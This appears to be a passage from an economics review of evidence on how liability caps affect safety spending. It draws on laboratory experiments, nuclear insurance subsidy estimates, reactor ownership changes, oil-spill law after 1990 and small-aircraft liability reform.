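In a laboratory, researchers can set the liability rule, pay subjects according to the results and record how much the subjects spend on safety. Very few have tested a cap this way. In most of the experiments below, the only limit on a subject's liability is the money the subject has, which can lead to different predictions about safety spending than a cap would.

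### Safety spending with and without liability

Angelova, Armantier and colleagues recruited 192 students at the University of Jena in Germany for *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (2013). The students first did sums for five minutes to earn their stake, so that they would think of the money as their own. The two lowest scorers in each of the six sessions then went home. The other 180 all made decisions as a firm, and learned only afterwards whether they had been the firm or its potential victim.

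Each student playing a firm started with 40 experimental currency units (ECU), worth about €6.70. In each of five rounds, the firm faced a 5% chance of an accident that would wipe out another student's stake, which was 30 ECU in some sessions and 50 in others. Spending 1 ECU cut the chance to 1% for that round. The students then played five more rounds with new partners.

Each session used one of three rules: no liability, strict liability or negligence. Under negligence, a firm was liable only if it had not bought safety in the round when the accident happened. A liable firm paid for the loss up to the amount of money it had, which was always enough to cover a loss of 30 ECU but never enough to cover one of 50.

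Buying safety was always socially worthwhile, because spending 1 ECU averted 1.2 ECU of expected harm to the poorer victim and 2 ECU to the richer one. But students who cared only about their own money would never buy it without liability and would always buy it under either of the other rules. The table compares that prediction with the average share of rounds in which students bought safety.

| Rule | Predicted | Victim loses 30 ECU (firm can pay in full) | Victim loses 50 ECU (firm cannot) |
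|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0% | 47% | 53% |
| Strict liability | 100% | 68% | 64% |
| Negligence | 100% | 69% | 72% |

Liability increased care, but by much less than the model predicts. Across both sizes of loss, students bought safety 50% of the time without liability, 66% under strict liability and 70% under negligence. The small gap between the two liability rules could easily be due to chance. The purchase rates imply an average accident risk of 3% a round without liability and about 2.4% under strict liability, compared with a social optimum of 1%.

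A rule of no liability is in effect a cap of zero. When the victim stood to lose 30 ECU, firms could have paid in full, so comparing this rule with strict liability tests the effect of a cap, though an extreme one. The cap reduced safety purchases by 21 percentage points, about a fifth of the predicted fall.

The comparison between losses of 30 and 50 ECU is no evidence about caps low enough to discourage safety spending. Garcia, Jacob and Lambert (2021), in *Efficiency of sharing liability rules*, thought it striking that the Jena students took no less care when they could not pay in full, but the model predicts no difference. Under strict liability, the safety measure is worth its price of 1 ECU to any firm with at least 25 ECU to lose, because cutting the risk of that loss by 4 percentage points saves 1 ECU on average. The Jena firms always had at least 35 ECU, so their limited funds acted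 like a cap below the full harm but still high enough to make the measure worth buying.

Liability mainly changed the behaviour of selfish students. Students who rated themselves as more selfish bought less safety when they had no liability, but self-rated selfishness made no detectable difference under either liability rule. About 27% of students almost never bought safety when they had no liability, compared with 8% under strict liability and 10% under negligence. In the second set of rounds, students without liability bought more safety when the victim had more to lose, which suggests that some of them were trying to protect the victim.

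The reason students with full liability did not always buy safety is less clear. With a 30 ECU loss, each purchase left a strictly liable firm only 0.2 ECU (about three euro cents) better off on average, which may have been too little to notice. But students took no more care when the loss was 50 ECU and the gain was at least twice as large. In an earlier version of the paper, Angelova, Attanasi and Hiriart (2012) found that students who described themselves as fond of risk bought safety only about half the time even when liable. They left this analysis out of the later version because a single hypothetical question is a poor measure of attitudes to risk.

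In Kornhauser and Schotter's *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (1990), limits on liability did not matter because the harm was small relative to the subjects' assets. No other participant suffered the harm. According to the Jena researchers' summary, subjects under a negligence rule kept steadily to the legal standard over 35 rounds, provided it was not far above the efficient level. Under strict liability, they spent too much on care at first and too little by the end. Care can therefore decline with experience even when people face the full cost of accidents, so a test of a cap needs a comparison group without one.

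### What happens when the limit is low enough to matter

Garcia, Jacob and Lambert did test limits low enough to remove the incentive to take care. They paired 240 students in Strasbourg as two firms polluting the same river, though the instructions left out the story. The harm was certain, and each firm could spend money to make it smaller. If the firms chose care levels I₁ and I₂ between 0 and 23, the total harm was

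500 × e^(−0.1 × (I₁ + I₂)).

Each firm owed half of the harm, up to the value of its assets. The best outcome for society required care of about 13 from each firm. The model predicted 10.7 from each if both could pay, since each bore only half the harm. It predicted that a firm with assets below about 48 would spend nothing.

Garcia and colleagues describe the limit on liability as insolvency, but when each firm is liable only for its own half of the damages, it works like a fixed cap. Firms paid for care out of separate income that victims could not claim, so spending on care never reduced the amount available for damages. A rich firm with liability capped at 20 would have faced the same choice as one of these firms with assets of 20.

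The students responded much as the model predicts. When the richer firm had assets of 120 and the poorer firm had 55, the poorer firm's care averaged 7.8. When the poorer firm had only 20, its care averaged 0.9 and was zero by the twentieth and last round. Its care fell less, from 9.0 to 3.1, under joint and several liability, which makes the richer firm pay whatever the poorer one cannot. This happened even though the rule gave the poorer firm no extra reason to spend.

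The result was worst when both firms had too little at stake, with assets of 80 and 20. The richer firms began with care of around 8, but by the last round no group averaged more than 0.2. Over all 20 rounds, harm averaged 423 under joint and several liability and 394 when each firm was liable only for its own half. When both firms could pay, average harm was 62 and 78, respectively.

Dari Mattiacci and de Geest predicted that spending to contain harm would drop suddenly at a threshold level of assets. In the experiment, this spending collapsed somewhere between assets of 55 and 20. The experiment tested no levels in between, so the decline could have been sudden or gradual.

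Care nearly vanished in Strasbourg, while half the Jena decisions made without liability were still careful. One likely reason is that no participant in Strasbourg played the victim, so once both firms were going to lose all their assets anyway, care benefited nobody in the room. In Jena, a student could protect another student for about 17 cents. The Strasbourg students also saw the harm in every round and could quickly learn that care gained them nothing. Accidents in Jena were rare, and behaviour there hardly changed over ten rounds.

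Other experiments support the idea that people consider more than their own expected payments. Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach (2024), in *Fines versus Damages*, kept the payment after an accident the same but changed who received it. People took less care when they faced a fine that would go to a good cause than when they would have to compensate the victim. *Laws and Norms* compared having no law with strict liability and negligence, and included versions enforced so weakly that obeying the law was not profitable. A later version, *Law and Norms*, concluded that a liability rule made people give more weight to strangers' uncompensated losses, whether or not it was a financial deterrent. Companies whose managers answer to shareholders may well not behave the same way, but if they did, even a low cap would leave them some reason to take care, because the law would still hold them responsible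 for the harm.

### When limited funds lead to more care

*Risk, Ambiguity and Efficient Liability Rules* (Lampach, Boun My and Spaeter, 2016) found, in an experiment with 160 Strasbourg students, that limited funds can also increase care. A firm had an income of 80 ECU, worth €8, and could spend 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 ECU on safety. An accident did 90 ECU of harm. Its probability was (98 − x)/(113 + x), where x was safety spending, falling from 87% with no spending to 9% at the maximum. Under unlimited liability, the firm paid for all the harm, out of its remaining income and a 100 ECU show-up fee. Under limited liability, it paid only what remained of its 80 ECU.

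When students knew these probabilities, they spent an average of 33.0 ECU under limited liability and 23.4 under unlimited liability, compared with the model's predictions of 40 and 20. The higher spending under limited liability fits Beard's result that a firm likely to go bankrupt may overspend on care.

However, the prediction of 40 ECU rested on a very small difference in expected earnings. Under limited liability, a firm that spent 40 could expect to keep 24.84 ECU, while one that spent 20 could expect to keep 24.81. The difference is worth about a quarter of a cent, so people had no strong reason to prefer either amount, and one would expect an average between the two. Even slight risk aversion would favour 40, which gave a much better chance of keeping something. Under unlimited liability, the difference was larger, with spending 20 better by 1.3 ECU.

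With a fixed cap, the model would have predicted no safety spending. If the firm had kept its show-up fee at risk but never owed more than 60 ECU, whatever it had spent on safety, its expected cost would have been 52 ECU with no safety spending and 55 ECU with 20 ECU of safety spending. The experiment therefore provides no support for the view that caps increase safety spending. Its accident risks were also hundreds of times higher than a nuclear plant's.

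Lampach and colleagues also ran a version in which students did not know the exact probabilities. The computer drew the accident from one of five urns, and students knew only that one urn was more likely than the others. Average spending was almost identical, at 28.5 ECU under limited liability and 28.9 under unlimited liability. Developers of a new technology are in a similar position, since they don't know the odds of a disaster either. But the researchers suspected that confusion over the complicated task might have hidden a real difference.

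### Capped liability for auditors

Auditors can face ruinous claims when they miss a fraud, and their industry has also debated liability caps. Koch and Schunk's *Limiting Liability?* (2013) came closer than the other studies to testing a partial cap, because it varied the amount that subjects could owe. Subjects with limited liability could pay any loss out of their show-up fee, while those with unlimited liability could lose their own money.

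In Koch and Schunk's experiment, subjects were more averse to risk and to unknown probabilities when their liability was unlimited. The experiment measured these attitudes rather than spending on safety, so it does not show how much a cap would reduce care. It does cast doubt on the models' common assumption that a decision-maker's attitude to risk stays the same when the law changes. If a higher cap also makes managers more cautious, it could increase care by more than the models predict, possibly beyond the efficient level. Koch and Schunk thought that unlimited liability might make it harder for some auditors to do their jobs properly.

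It is hard to tell whether the experimental result came from the size of the possible loss or from whose money was at stake. People may worry less about losing a fee they have just been given than about losing their own cash. A liability cap changes how much a utility or an AI developer can lose, but the firm is risking its own money with or without the cap.

### From students to companies

All these experiments used small stakes. The average student earned about €9 in Jena and between €20 and €26 in the two Strasbourg experiments, and nobody risked bankruptcy. Except in the tests with unknown probabilities, subjects also knew the accident risk and how much safety spending would reduce it. A company has to estimate both, and its estimates may be biased towards whatever saves money.

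Each student also decided alone. In a company, an engineer may see the danger while an executive sets the budget, and both may have left before an accident happens. The students took care partly out of concern for someone in the same room, so the Jena result could understate how far a cap would reduce care in a company. Other features of the experiment could make it overstate the effect. A Jena firm with no liability lost nothing in an accident, whereas a utility would lose its reactor. The students also had no regulator to satisfy or reputation to protect.

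The experiments also had no insurer to set premiums or inspect the students' safety measures, so they did not test the predictions about compulsory insurance. This is a serious gap for nuclear power and shipping, where insurance is compulsory.

Researchers could test partial caps directly with only a small change to the Jena design. They could give every firm 40 ECU, set the victim's loss at 30, and cap strict liability at 10, 20 or 30. The model predicts no safety spending under the two lower caps and full spending under the highest. None of these experiments made that comparison.

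## Estimates from nuclear insurance premiums and safety upgrades

Economists have used reactor owners' accident insurance and their decisions about when to install safety equipment to work out how liability affects their incentives. The Price-Anderson Act covers every commercial reactor in the United States, so these studies could not compare capped American owners with uncapped ones, and most relied on a model instead.

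### How soon owners would install new equipment

After a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the NRC told all plants to improve their handling of emergencies. They had to add screens showing operators the most important safety readings, rewrite their emergency procedures and set up centres for monitoring an accident. The NRC planned a separate schedule for each plant, with no common deadline, so owners had some say over the timing. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) uses that timing as its measure of care.

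In their model, a utility gains by waiting, because the equipment gets cheaper as other firms learn how to build it. It gains by acting early, because the equipment protects its future income from an accident. The model finds the installation date that is worth most to the utility, using these assumptions:

- The yearly chance of an accident is 0.03% without the equipment and 0.027% with it.
- The first buyers pay $17 million. Half of that price falls by 10% a year.
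- State regulators let the owner recover 90% of the cost through electricity prices.
- An accident costs the owner about $100 million a year for replacement power, beyond what its customers pay.
- The owner also pays a retrospective premium, which it cannot pass on to customers.

The law at the time capped the retrospective premium at $5 million per reactor. Dubin and Rothwell tried higher amounts, and also a premium discount for owners who had installed the equipment. The table shows how many years an average plant would wait before installing it.

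| Maximum retrospective premium | No discount | 10% discount | 20% discount | 30% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 3.81 | 3.75 | 3.69 | 3.64 |
| $25 million | 3.73 | 3.45 | 3.18 | 2.92 |
| $65 million | 3.58 | 2.88 | 2.24 | 1.65 |
| $105 million | 3.43 | 2.35 | 1.40 | 0.54 |

Raising the premium from $5 million to $65 million brought installation forward by less than three months, while adding a 30% discount brought it forward by almost two more years. Linking the premium to safety therefore mattered far more than its size, although a discount on a $5 million premium had little effect.

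When all owners pay the same amount, the equipment reduces an owner's expected premium only by making an accident at its own reactor less likely. With a $65 million premium, this reduction is worth 0.003% of $65 million, or $1,950 a year. A 30% discount saves the owner $19.5 million whenever it has to pay, including after an accident at another company's reactor.

The size of the premium also mattered little because the owner had so much else to lose. At the model's 3% discount rate, $100 million a year for 30 years is worth about $2 billion today, so another $60 million barely changes the calculation. This supports Burger's point in *Duke Power* about utilities' own losses, but only for modest increases in liability. Extrapolating from the no-discount column suggests that an owner liable for somewhat more than $1 billion would install the equipment immediately. Dubin and Rothwell did not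 simulate liability that high, and the bills then before Congress mostly proposed payments of $5 million to $100 million per reactor.

Installing the equipment after 1.65 years instead of 3.58 would avert about one accident for every 17,000 reactors, but each owner would pay about $1.3 million more for equipment that was still getting cheaper. Before counting interest, that is worthwhile only if an accident would do more than about $23 billion of harm, including damage to the plant. Under Dubin and Rothwell's own assumptions, the case for faster installation therefore depends on how bad an accident would be, although they thought it would benefit society at little cost.

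These dates are simulated on the assumption that managers respond to very small sums. Peter Huber and Donnamarie McCarthy had argued in 1986 that engineers and financial analysts could not make such fine calculations about safety. Dubin and Rothwell replied that utility executives behave rationally even if they cannot explain their reasons. Still, it is hard to believe that a utility would reschedule a $17 million project to save $1,950 a year. The advantage of linking payments to safety is more credible than any particular date in the table, because it involves much larger sums.

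The insurer already adjusted premiums for the first layer of cover in a similar way, cutting a plant's premium by up to 20% or raising it by up to 30% according to its safety record. Dubin and Rothwell suggested dividing the retrospective payments in the same proportions, so that riskier plants would pay more and the total would stay the same. A Senate bill would have let the NRC charge less for plants that posed a smaller hazard, but it failed in 1986.

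Owners still pay equal retrospective premiums. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) objects that this pooling gives no operator a reason to consider the hazards of its own plant. This objection is overstated, given the adjustments to the first layer, but the simulation suggests that the upper layer provides very little incentive. Defenders reply that sharing the bill makes owners police one another. Earth Track's *Liability reform and oil spills*, a critique of energy subsidies, calls this theory "far from proven" and points to near misses at American reactors since Three Mile Island.

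### When owners actually installed it

In *Risk and reactor safety systems adoption* (1989), Dubin and Rothwell also studied when utilities actually installed the new screens. Owners installed them sooner at plants with more equipment failures and operating errors that shut the reactor down for over 72 hours. Dubin and Rothwell took this as support for their model, in which owners act sooner when an accident is more likely.

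Liability may not be the reason. An unreliable plant loses revenue each time it shuts down, so its owner has a strong motive to fix it even without liability to the public. The NRC may also have pressed the owners of troubled plants for earlier dates.

*The Economics of Nuclear Power* (Horst, 2006) reports that the study also did not find that plants in heavily populated areas installed the equipment any faster. An accident near a city would harm more people, so an owner that expected to pay for the harm should have installed it sooner there. Horst thought the result might mean that the Price-Anderson Act gives owners too little reason to reduce risk, and that regulators have limited ability to fit their rules to each location.

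This is some of the most direct evidence from reactors that owners neglect harm they will not pay for. But it concerns one piece of equipment, and a real difference can go undetected. Owners without a liability cap might also have ignored the surrounding population, perhaps because they expected bankruptcy to limit what they paid.

### Estimating the subsidy from premiums

Without a liability cap, nuclear plant owners would need to insure against much larger claims. The premiums they avoid are an implicit subsidy, and its size indicates how much expected harm the cap lets them ignore. Dubin and Rothwell's *Subsidy To Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (1990) estimated the subsidy by combining what insurers charged for smaller losses with experts' views on the worst case.

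The average owner in 1984 paid about $400,000 a year to insure the first $160 million of damage outside the plant. Dubin and Rothwell assumed that 30% of this covered the insurer's costs and profit, which left $280,000 in expected claims. Let P(q) be the chance in a given year that a reactor has an accident doing more than q million dollars of damage off the site. The premium then gives one equation, in millions of dollars:

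(expected damage from accidents of $1 million to $160 million) + 160 × P(160) = 0.28.

The second term covers larger accidents, for which the insurer pays $160 million and no more. Another equation comes from a 1985 NRC assessment, which put the worst case at $10 billion of damage with a yearly chance of 0.00008%:

P(10,000) = 0.0000008.

To draw a curve through these two facts, one has to assume its shape. Dubin and Rothwell used a curve that Heyes and Liston-Heyes trace to engineering models in which a serious accident results from a series of independent failures:

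P(q) = 1 / (1 + e^(a + b × ln q)).

Horst solves the two equations for the two unknowns and finds that a is about 2.61 and b is about 1.24. On that curve, a reactor has a 0.0029% chance each year of doing more than $560 million of damage, the cap before 1988. Adding up P(q) for each million dollars between $560 million and $10 billion gives the expected damage above the cap, which is $33,000 per reactor each year.

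Dubin and Rothwell themselves estimated the subsidy at $60 million, falling to $21 million after 1988, when Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion. These figures soon entered legal and political debates. At the trial over Canada's cap in the 1990s, Ralph Winter cited an estimate of $22 million a year, which he said equalled roughly half the capital cost of a reactor.

Later work found two mistakes. Dubin and Rothwell had read the insurance policy as covering only accidents with total damage below $160 million, when it covered the first $160 million of any accident. Heyes and Liston-Heyes corrected this and estimated $13.3 million before 1988 and $2.3 million after. Horst then found that both pairs of economists had used the formula for the probability density of the logarithm of damage without the factor, b/q, that converts it into a density for damage itself. Restoring this factor lowered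 the estimates to $33,000 and $3,000.

The corrected curve is not believable either. It gives each reactor a 6.8% chance every year of causing more than $1 million of off-site damage, which would mean about seven such accidents a year among 100 reactors. Horst showed that any curve satisfying the premium equation must put this annual chance above 0.175%, which is much higher than other estimates of accident risk at the time.

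Owners could get 70% of a premium back after ten years without losses, so the premium overstated what insurers expected to pay. Horst allowed for these refunds and set the chance of an accident at 0.057%. Because the NRC's worst case of $10 billion counted only property damage, not deaths or injuries, he also tried an arbitrary figure of $500 billion to see how much the answer would change.

| Estimate, per reactor each year | Before 1988 | After 1988 |
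|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $60 million | $21 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, policy terms corrected | $13.3 million | $2.3 million |
| Horst, curve corrected as well | $33,000 | $3,000 |
| Horst, with refunds and a 0.057% accident chance | $239,000 | $3,000 |
| Horst, the same with a $500 billion worst case | $5.1 million | $3.2 million |

Raising the cap to about $7 billion removes most of the subsidy if the worst case is $10 billion, because little damage exceeds the cap, but most of the subsidy remains if the worst case is $500 billion. The estimate of the subsidy after 1988 therefore depends mainly on the experts' worst case, which can't be confirmed from premiums.

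Heyes and Liston-Heyes also report estimates for the Darlington plant in Ontario, where the liability cap was C$75 million. They considered worst-case damage of C$1 billion to C$100 billion, with a yearly probability of one in a million or one in 100,000. The estimated subsidy ranged from C$670,000 to C$208 million per reactor each year (0.01 to 3.58 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour).

The Canadian study prints the same formula with the same factor missing, so its figures are probably too high as well. The insurer expected to pay C$87,500 a year on a C$75 million policy, so the annual chance of an accident above C$75 million could be at most 0.117%. If every such accident did C$10 billion of damage, expected damage would be C$11.7 million a year. The study's estimate for a C$10 billion worst case is C$11.5 million, even in the scenario where the chance of that worst case is only 0.001%. For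 that estimate to be right, nearly every accident above C$75 million would have to be a worst case, and worst cases would have to happen more than 100 times as often as the scenario assumes.

### How much the subsidy reveals about safety

Heyes came to distrust the whole approach, and in *Regulation* he called both sets of American estimates "at best, unreliable and, at worst, deeply flawed". The method assumes that someone at the insurance company knows the true risk and has priced it correctly, and Heyes was sure that nobody did. In 1987, Dubin and Rothwell had already calculated that premiums implied an accident risk at least 30 times the NRC's estimate. They concluded that either the insurance was very expensive to administer or insurers thought reactors were much more dangerous than regulators did.

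Heyes guessed that the subsidy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $26 million to $1.6 billion a year for a reactor of the size Dubin and Rothwell assumed. He also wrote that his work with Liston-Heyes suggested 2 to 3 cents, but their estimate of $2.3 million a year comes to about 0.04 cents.

Depending on which estimate of the subsidy is right, removing the cap would give an owner almost no new reason to invest in safety or a substantial one. Suppose the owner had to insure all the damage at a premium that matched the risk. Halving the chance of every accident that exceeds the cap would then save it about half the current subsidy. That is $1,500 a year on Horst's corrected estimate, $1.2 million on the Heyes and Liston-Heyes estimate, and $13 million at the bottom of Heyes's range.

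Even a reliable estimate of the subsidy would not show how owners respond to it. Winter told the Canadian court he was confident that the cap made accidents more likely, but he could not say whether the increase was 13% or 35%. He did not think anyone could give a precise figure.

Horst also objected that these estimates assume an owner without a cap would pay for all the damage and keep operating. The owner might instead go bankrupt after an accident or close the plant before one. The cap cannot be worth more to an owner than the profit the owner would lose by closing, so estimates that ignore this limit can be too high.

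In Horst's model, a lower cap can even make plants safer. The model's regulators want reactors to keep running, so they can demand safety spending only up to the point where an owner would rather close. Lower liability leaves the owner with more money, which regulators can require it to spend on safety. This depends on regulators being able to see what owners spend and taking full advantage of it. But if regulators took all the savings, owners would gain nothing from the lower cap, and the industry would have little reason to lobby as hard as it has to keep the Price-Anderson Act.

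### Reactors sold to competitive companies

Reactor sales in the United States allowed a partial test of whether owners seeking profit neglect safety. From the late 1990s, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that charged market prices for power. Regulators had generally let the utilities charge prices that covered their costs, so the new owners had more to gain from cutting spending.

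Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with changes over the same period at those they kept. This controls for nationwide trends and lasting differences between the two groups. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) reported fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions at the sold reactors, and less radiation exposure for workers. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that output also rose by 10 percentage points after the same sales.

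It is less certain that the sales improved safety than that they did no obvious harm. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis of unplanned emergency shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems with its data and methods. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in *Comment* (2019). Even if Lei and Tsai are right, their results do not show that the sales made reactors less safe.

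Hausman's explanation is that safety problems cost money long before anyone outside the plant gets hurt. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so its owner loses a large profit each day it stands idle, and a company selling at market prices cannot recover that loss from customers as easily as a regulated utility can. Horst cites the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. After a near-accident there, the NRC fined the owner about $6 million, but repairs and replacement power reportedly cost it hundreds of millions.

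Hausman's study tested the effect of the profit motive, not the effect of the cap, which applied equally to both groups of reactors. Hausman also could not measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and had to assume that plants with fewer minor events were less likely to have a major one. That assumption is reasonable for maintenance, which prevents both, but less convincing for a stronger containment building, which does nothing to keep a reactor running and matters only after an accident has begun. Models predict that a cap will reduce spending on this kind of protection most abruptly.

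Hausman thought that limited liability left owners with too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, and that her results depended on a regulator willing to shut down unsafe plants. She warned that her results might not hold for a plant close to retirement, because its owner has few future profits to protect and might skip some repairs.

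## Studies of what happened when liability limits changed

Serious reactor accidents are too rare for researchers to compare their frequency before and after a change in the law. Oil spills are more common, and in August 1990 the Oil Pollution Act raised the limit on tanker owners' liability for them under US federal law. The limit had generally been $150 per gross ton. The Act raised it to $1,200, or from $7.5 million to $60 million for a 50,000-ton ship. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, counted 23 coastal states with their own oil spill laws, 20 of which set no limit.

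### Oil spills after 1990

Kim (2002), in *Ten years after the enactment of the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, found that the number and volume of tanker and barge spills in American waters fell considerably after the Act, and took this as a sign that the Act had worked. Yearly figures that Brooks published show that the volume fell much more suddenly than the number.

| Years | Spills per year | Gallons spilled per year |
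|---|---|---|
| 1980–84 | 973 | 4.2 million |
| 1985–90 | 658 | 5.2 million |
| 1991–96 | 525 | 0.8 million |

Ships and barges spilled less oil in every year from 1991 to 1996 than in any year of the 1980s. Leaving out 1989, when the *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons, makes little difference. But the number of spills had already fallen by almost half between 1980 and 1990, under the old limits.

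This is roughly what the models predict. Owners already paid for small spills in full, so a higher limit should mainly have given them more reason to prevent large ones. But a few wrecks account for most of the oil spilled in a bad year, so six years without a huge spill could be partly luck.

Double hulls are the obvious alternative explanation, because the same Act required them. Homan and Steiner, who had both worked for the US Coast Guard, tried to separate the two in *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills* (2008). They modelled the yearly number of spills over 10,000 gallons from 1976 to 2004, allowing for the amount of petroleum shipped, the price of oil, and the number and average size of the world's tankers. They added one variable for the share of tankers with double hulls and another for the years from 1991 onward.

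Homan and Steiner estimated that the Oil Pollution Act of 1990's other measures cut the annual number of large spills by about 63%, on top of any effect from double hulls. For all spills over 1,000 gallons, their figures imply a cut of about 45%. The timing also suggests that double hulls were not the main cause, since owners did not have to start replacing existing ships until the mid-1990s. When Homan and Steiner used quarterly data, they still found a fall in large spills after 1990, but no detectable effect from double hulls.

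It is much less clear that liability caused the fall. The variable marking the years from 1991 onward captures everything that changed around then, and the Coast Guard issued more than 30 rules under the Act, including requirements for emergency plans. Inspections and audits also improved. Homan and Steiner had no comparison country, and their model does not separately account for the decline in spills that was already under way. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) also considered international rules and the industry's own initiatives as possible influences on spills.

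The *Exxon Valdez* accident may itself have made shipowners more careful, because it gave them a new reason to worry about spills before Congress changed the law. By Brooks's account, Exxon faced about $2 billion in restoration costs, more than $300 million in private settlements and a $287 million jury award to fishermen for a spill that happened under the old law.

Homan and Steiner also estimated that without the Act there would have been 26 large spills in 2004, rather than the five that occurred. This estimate is less credible than their 63% figure because it extrapolates 14 years ahead from only 15 yearly observations, and because the same method predicts a large increase in spills over 1,000 gallons after a long decline.

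Research on fines looks more directly at what owners pay for each gallon spilled. Resources' *Oil Spills* describes a 2000 study by Weber and Crew, which found that American penalties per gallon were relatively high for small spills and very low for large ones. This resembles a liability cap, above which further gallons cost the owner nothing. Weber and Crew estimated that raising the fine for large spills from $1 to $2 a gallon cut the amount spilled by half. That seems too large an effect for an extra dollar, given that the *Exxon Valdez* spill cost Exxon more than $200 a gallon. The higher fines may have coincided with stricter enforcement in general.

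### Who carried the oil

While Congress was debating the Act, a tanker owners' association warned that unlimited liability would drive responsible carriers out of American waters and that single-ship companies with few assets would replace them. Such companies are judgment-proof, so higher limits would have little effect on them, and spills might become more common.

Brooks found the opposite. He used Army Corps of Engineers records to calculate the share of crude oil shipped between American ports that travelled on vessels operated by about 20 of the largest oil companies. That share was between 27% and 29% in every year from 1982 to 1989, then jumped to 62% in 1990 and reached 67% by 1992. He used Britain, where the law did not change, as a comparison. Between 1989 and 1990, the amount of domestic crude that large oil companies carried on their own tankers rose by 114% in the United States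 and 12% in Britain, and the British increase disappeared the next year.

Brooks's explanation is that an oil company cannot be sure of escaping liability by hiring someone else's ship. In his numerical example, a carrier can pay for only half the harm from a spill, so it takes less care. The oil company still profits from hiring it if there is less than a 70% chance that a court will make the oil company pay the rest. If the harm from a spill doubles, that threshold falls to 57%. Higher liability can therefore discourage a rich firm from using contractors with little money, but only if victims have some chance of collecting from the rich firm. Florida, for example, made the owner of the oil liable for cleanup costs that the ship's owner did not pay.

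Oil companies also looked for ways to limit what they could lose. Exxon moved its shipping into a subsidiary called SeaRiver, though it denied doing so to avoid liability. Texaco took its name off 31 tankers, while Ashland and Marathon sold their Great Lakes fleets. One entrepreneur offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, for 10 cents a barrel.

The Act may not fully explain the jump in 1990, because Congress did not pass it until August. Assuming steady shipments, if the large companies had kept their old share through July and then carried every barrel for the rest of the year, their share for 1990 would have been only about 58%. Some of the shift must therefore have come before the Act. The companies may have been reacting to the *Exxon Valdez*, or to the states that started changing their laws in 1989.

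It is also odd that these companies' share of American tanker capacity barely changed until 1993. A change in how the records assigned ships to operators could cause a similar jump, although Brooks reported no such change. The later ownership figures are easier to interpret. Between 1990 and 1996, independent owners cut their American tanker capacity by nearly half, while the large oil companies cut theirs by only about an eighth. The industry therefore does not appear to have shifted its oil to companies with few assets to lose.

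### Firms with too little to lose

Other industries seem to have responded in the way the tanker owners predicted. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), whom Brooks quotes, estimated that the incentive to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20%. They thought large firms had closed hazardous operations and contracted the work out to small ones.

The difference may lie in how soon the harm appears. Ringleb and Wiggins studied latent hazards, such as exposure to substances that make people ill years later. By then a small contractor may have closed, and its former customers may be hard to connect with the illness. An oil spill is visible the day it happens, and the oil's owner is usually easy to identify.

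Two later studies examined firms whose liability was limited by their assets or corporate structure. Boomhower (2019) studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to post bonds or similar cover for environmental costs they might otherwise have escaped through bankruptcy. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially and their output fell, while most large producers, which could already pay, were unaffected. The contrast makes the result more convincing, because a change in oil prices or state inspections would probably have affected large producers too.

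Akey and Appel (2021) studied a change in the other direction, a 1998 US Supreme Court ruling that made it harder to hold parent companies liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Lower courts had disagreed, so the ruling gave new protection to parents in some parts of the country but not in others. Subsidiaries whose parents gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic pollution than the comparison group. The increase seems to have come from lower investment in pollution control rather than higher production. The main alternative explanation is that something else changed in those places at the same time.

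These two studies are good evidence for the mechanism in the economic models. Firms took more care when they had to set aside money for the harm they might do, and less when the law protected more of their owners' assets from claims. In Texas, small producers that could already escape their debts through bankruptcy took more care only when the state made them arrange the money in advance, which shows why raising a statutory cap may do nothing by itself.

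### Small aircraft and their owners

Airlines' decision to give up the Warsaw limits in the 1990s makes a poor test of whether caps affect safety. Passengers on the same aircraft could be subject to different limits, depending on their tickets, but the airline could hardly take less care over the safety of some than of others. Fatal crashes are also rare, and many airlines gave up the limits around the same time, so there are few others to compare them with.

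A 1994 law on small aircraft provides a better test, although of a different question. Before then, American makers of small aircraft could be sued over any aircraft they had ever built, and thousands from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. Cessna and Beech had stopped making small aircraft, and Piper had gone bankrupt. Congress responded by ending makers' liability for accidents involving aircraft that were at least 18 years old and had fewer than 20 seats, in effect capping liability for these older aircraft at zero.

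Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that accidents became less likely once an aircraft was no longer covered by product liability. In their 2008 working paper, they followed 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and compared those over and under 18 years old, before and after the law. Allowing for age, model and year of manufacture, they estimated that the law cut the chance of an accident by 11%, from a base of 0.74% a year. Tabarrok gave the published estimate as 13.6% in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

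Several checks support the result. Aircraft that turned 18 after the law had passed also became about 12% less likely to have an accident. When Helland and Tabarrok repeated the test as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, they found no such fall. A narrower comparison of 17- and 19-year-old aircraft showed a fall of about 15%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

The makers could not have caused the fall, because they had built these aircraft at least 18 years earlier. Owners and pilots had changed their behaviour because they could no longer sue the maker after a crash, and so had more to lose from one. The share of aircraft in active use fell by about 5%, and the proportion of flying done at night fell by about two thirds. Night flying is more dangerous, as 28% of accidents at night are fatal, compared with 15% by day. Pilots also wore seat belts and filed flight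 plans more often. Tabarrok thought the fall was largely due to changes in how much and what kind of flying people did, so the law seems to have worked through these changes at least as much as by making people take more care.

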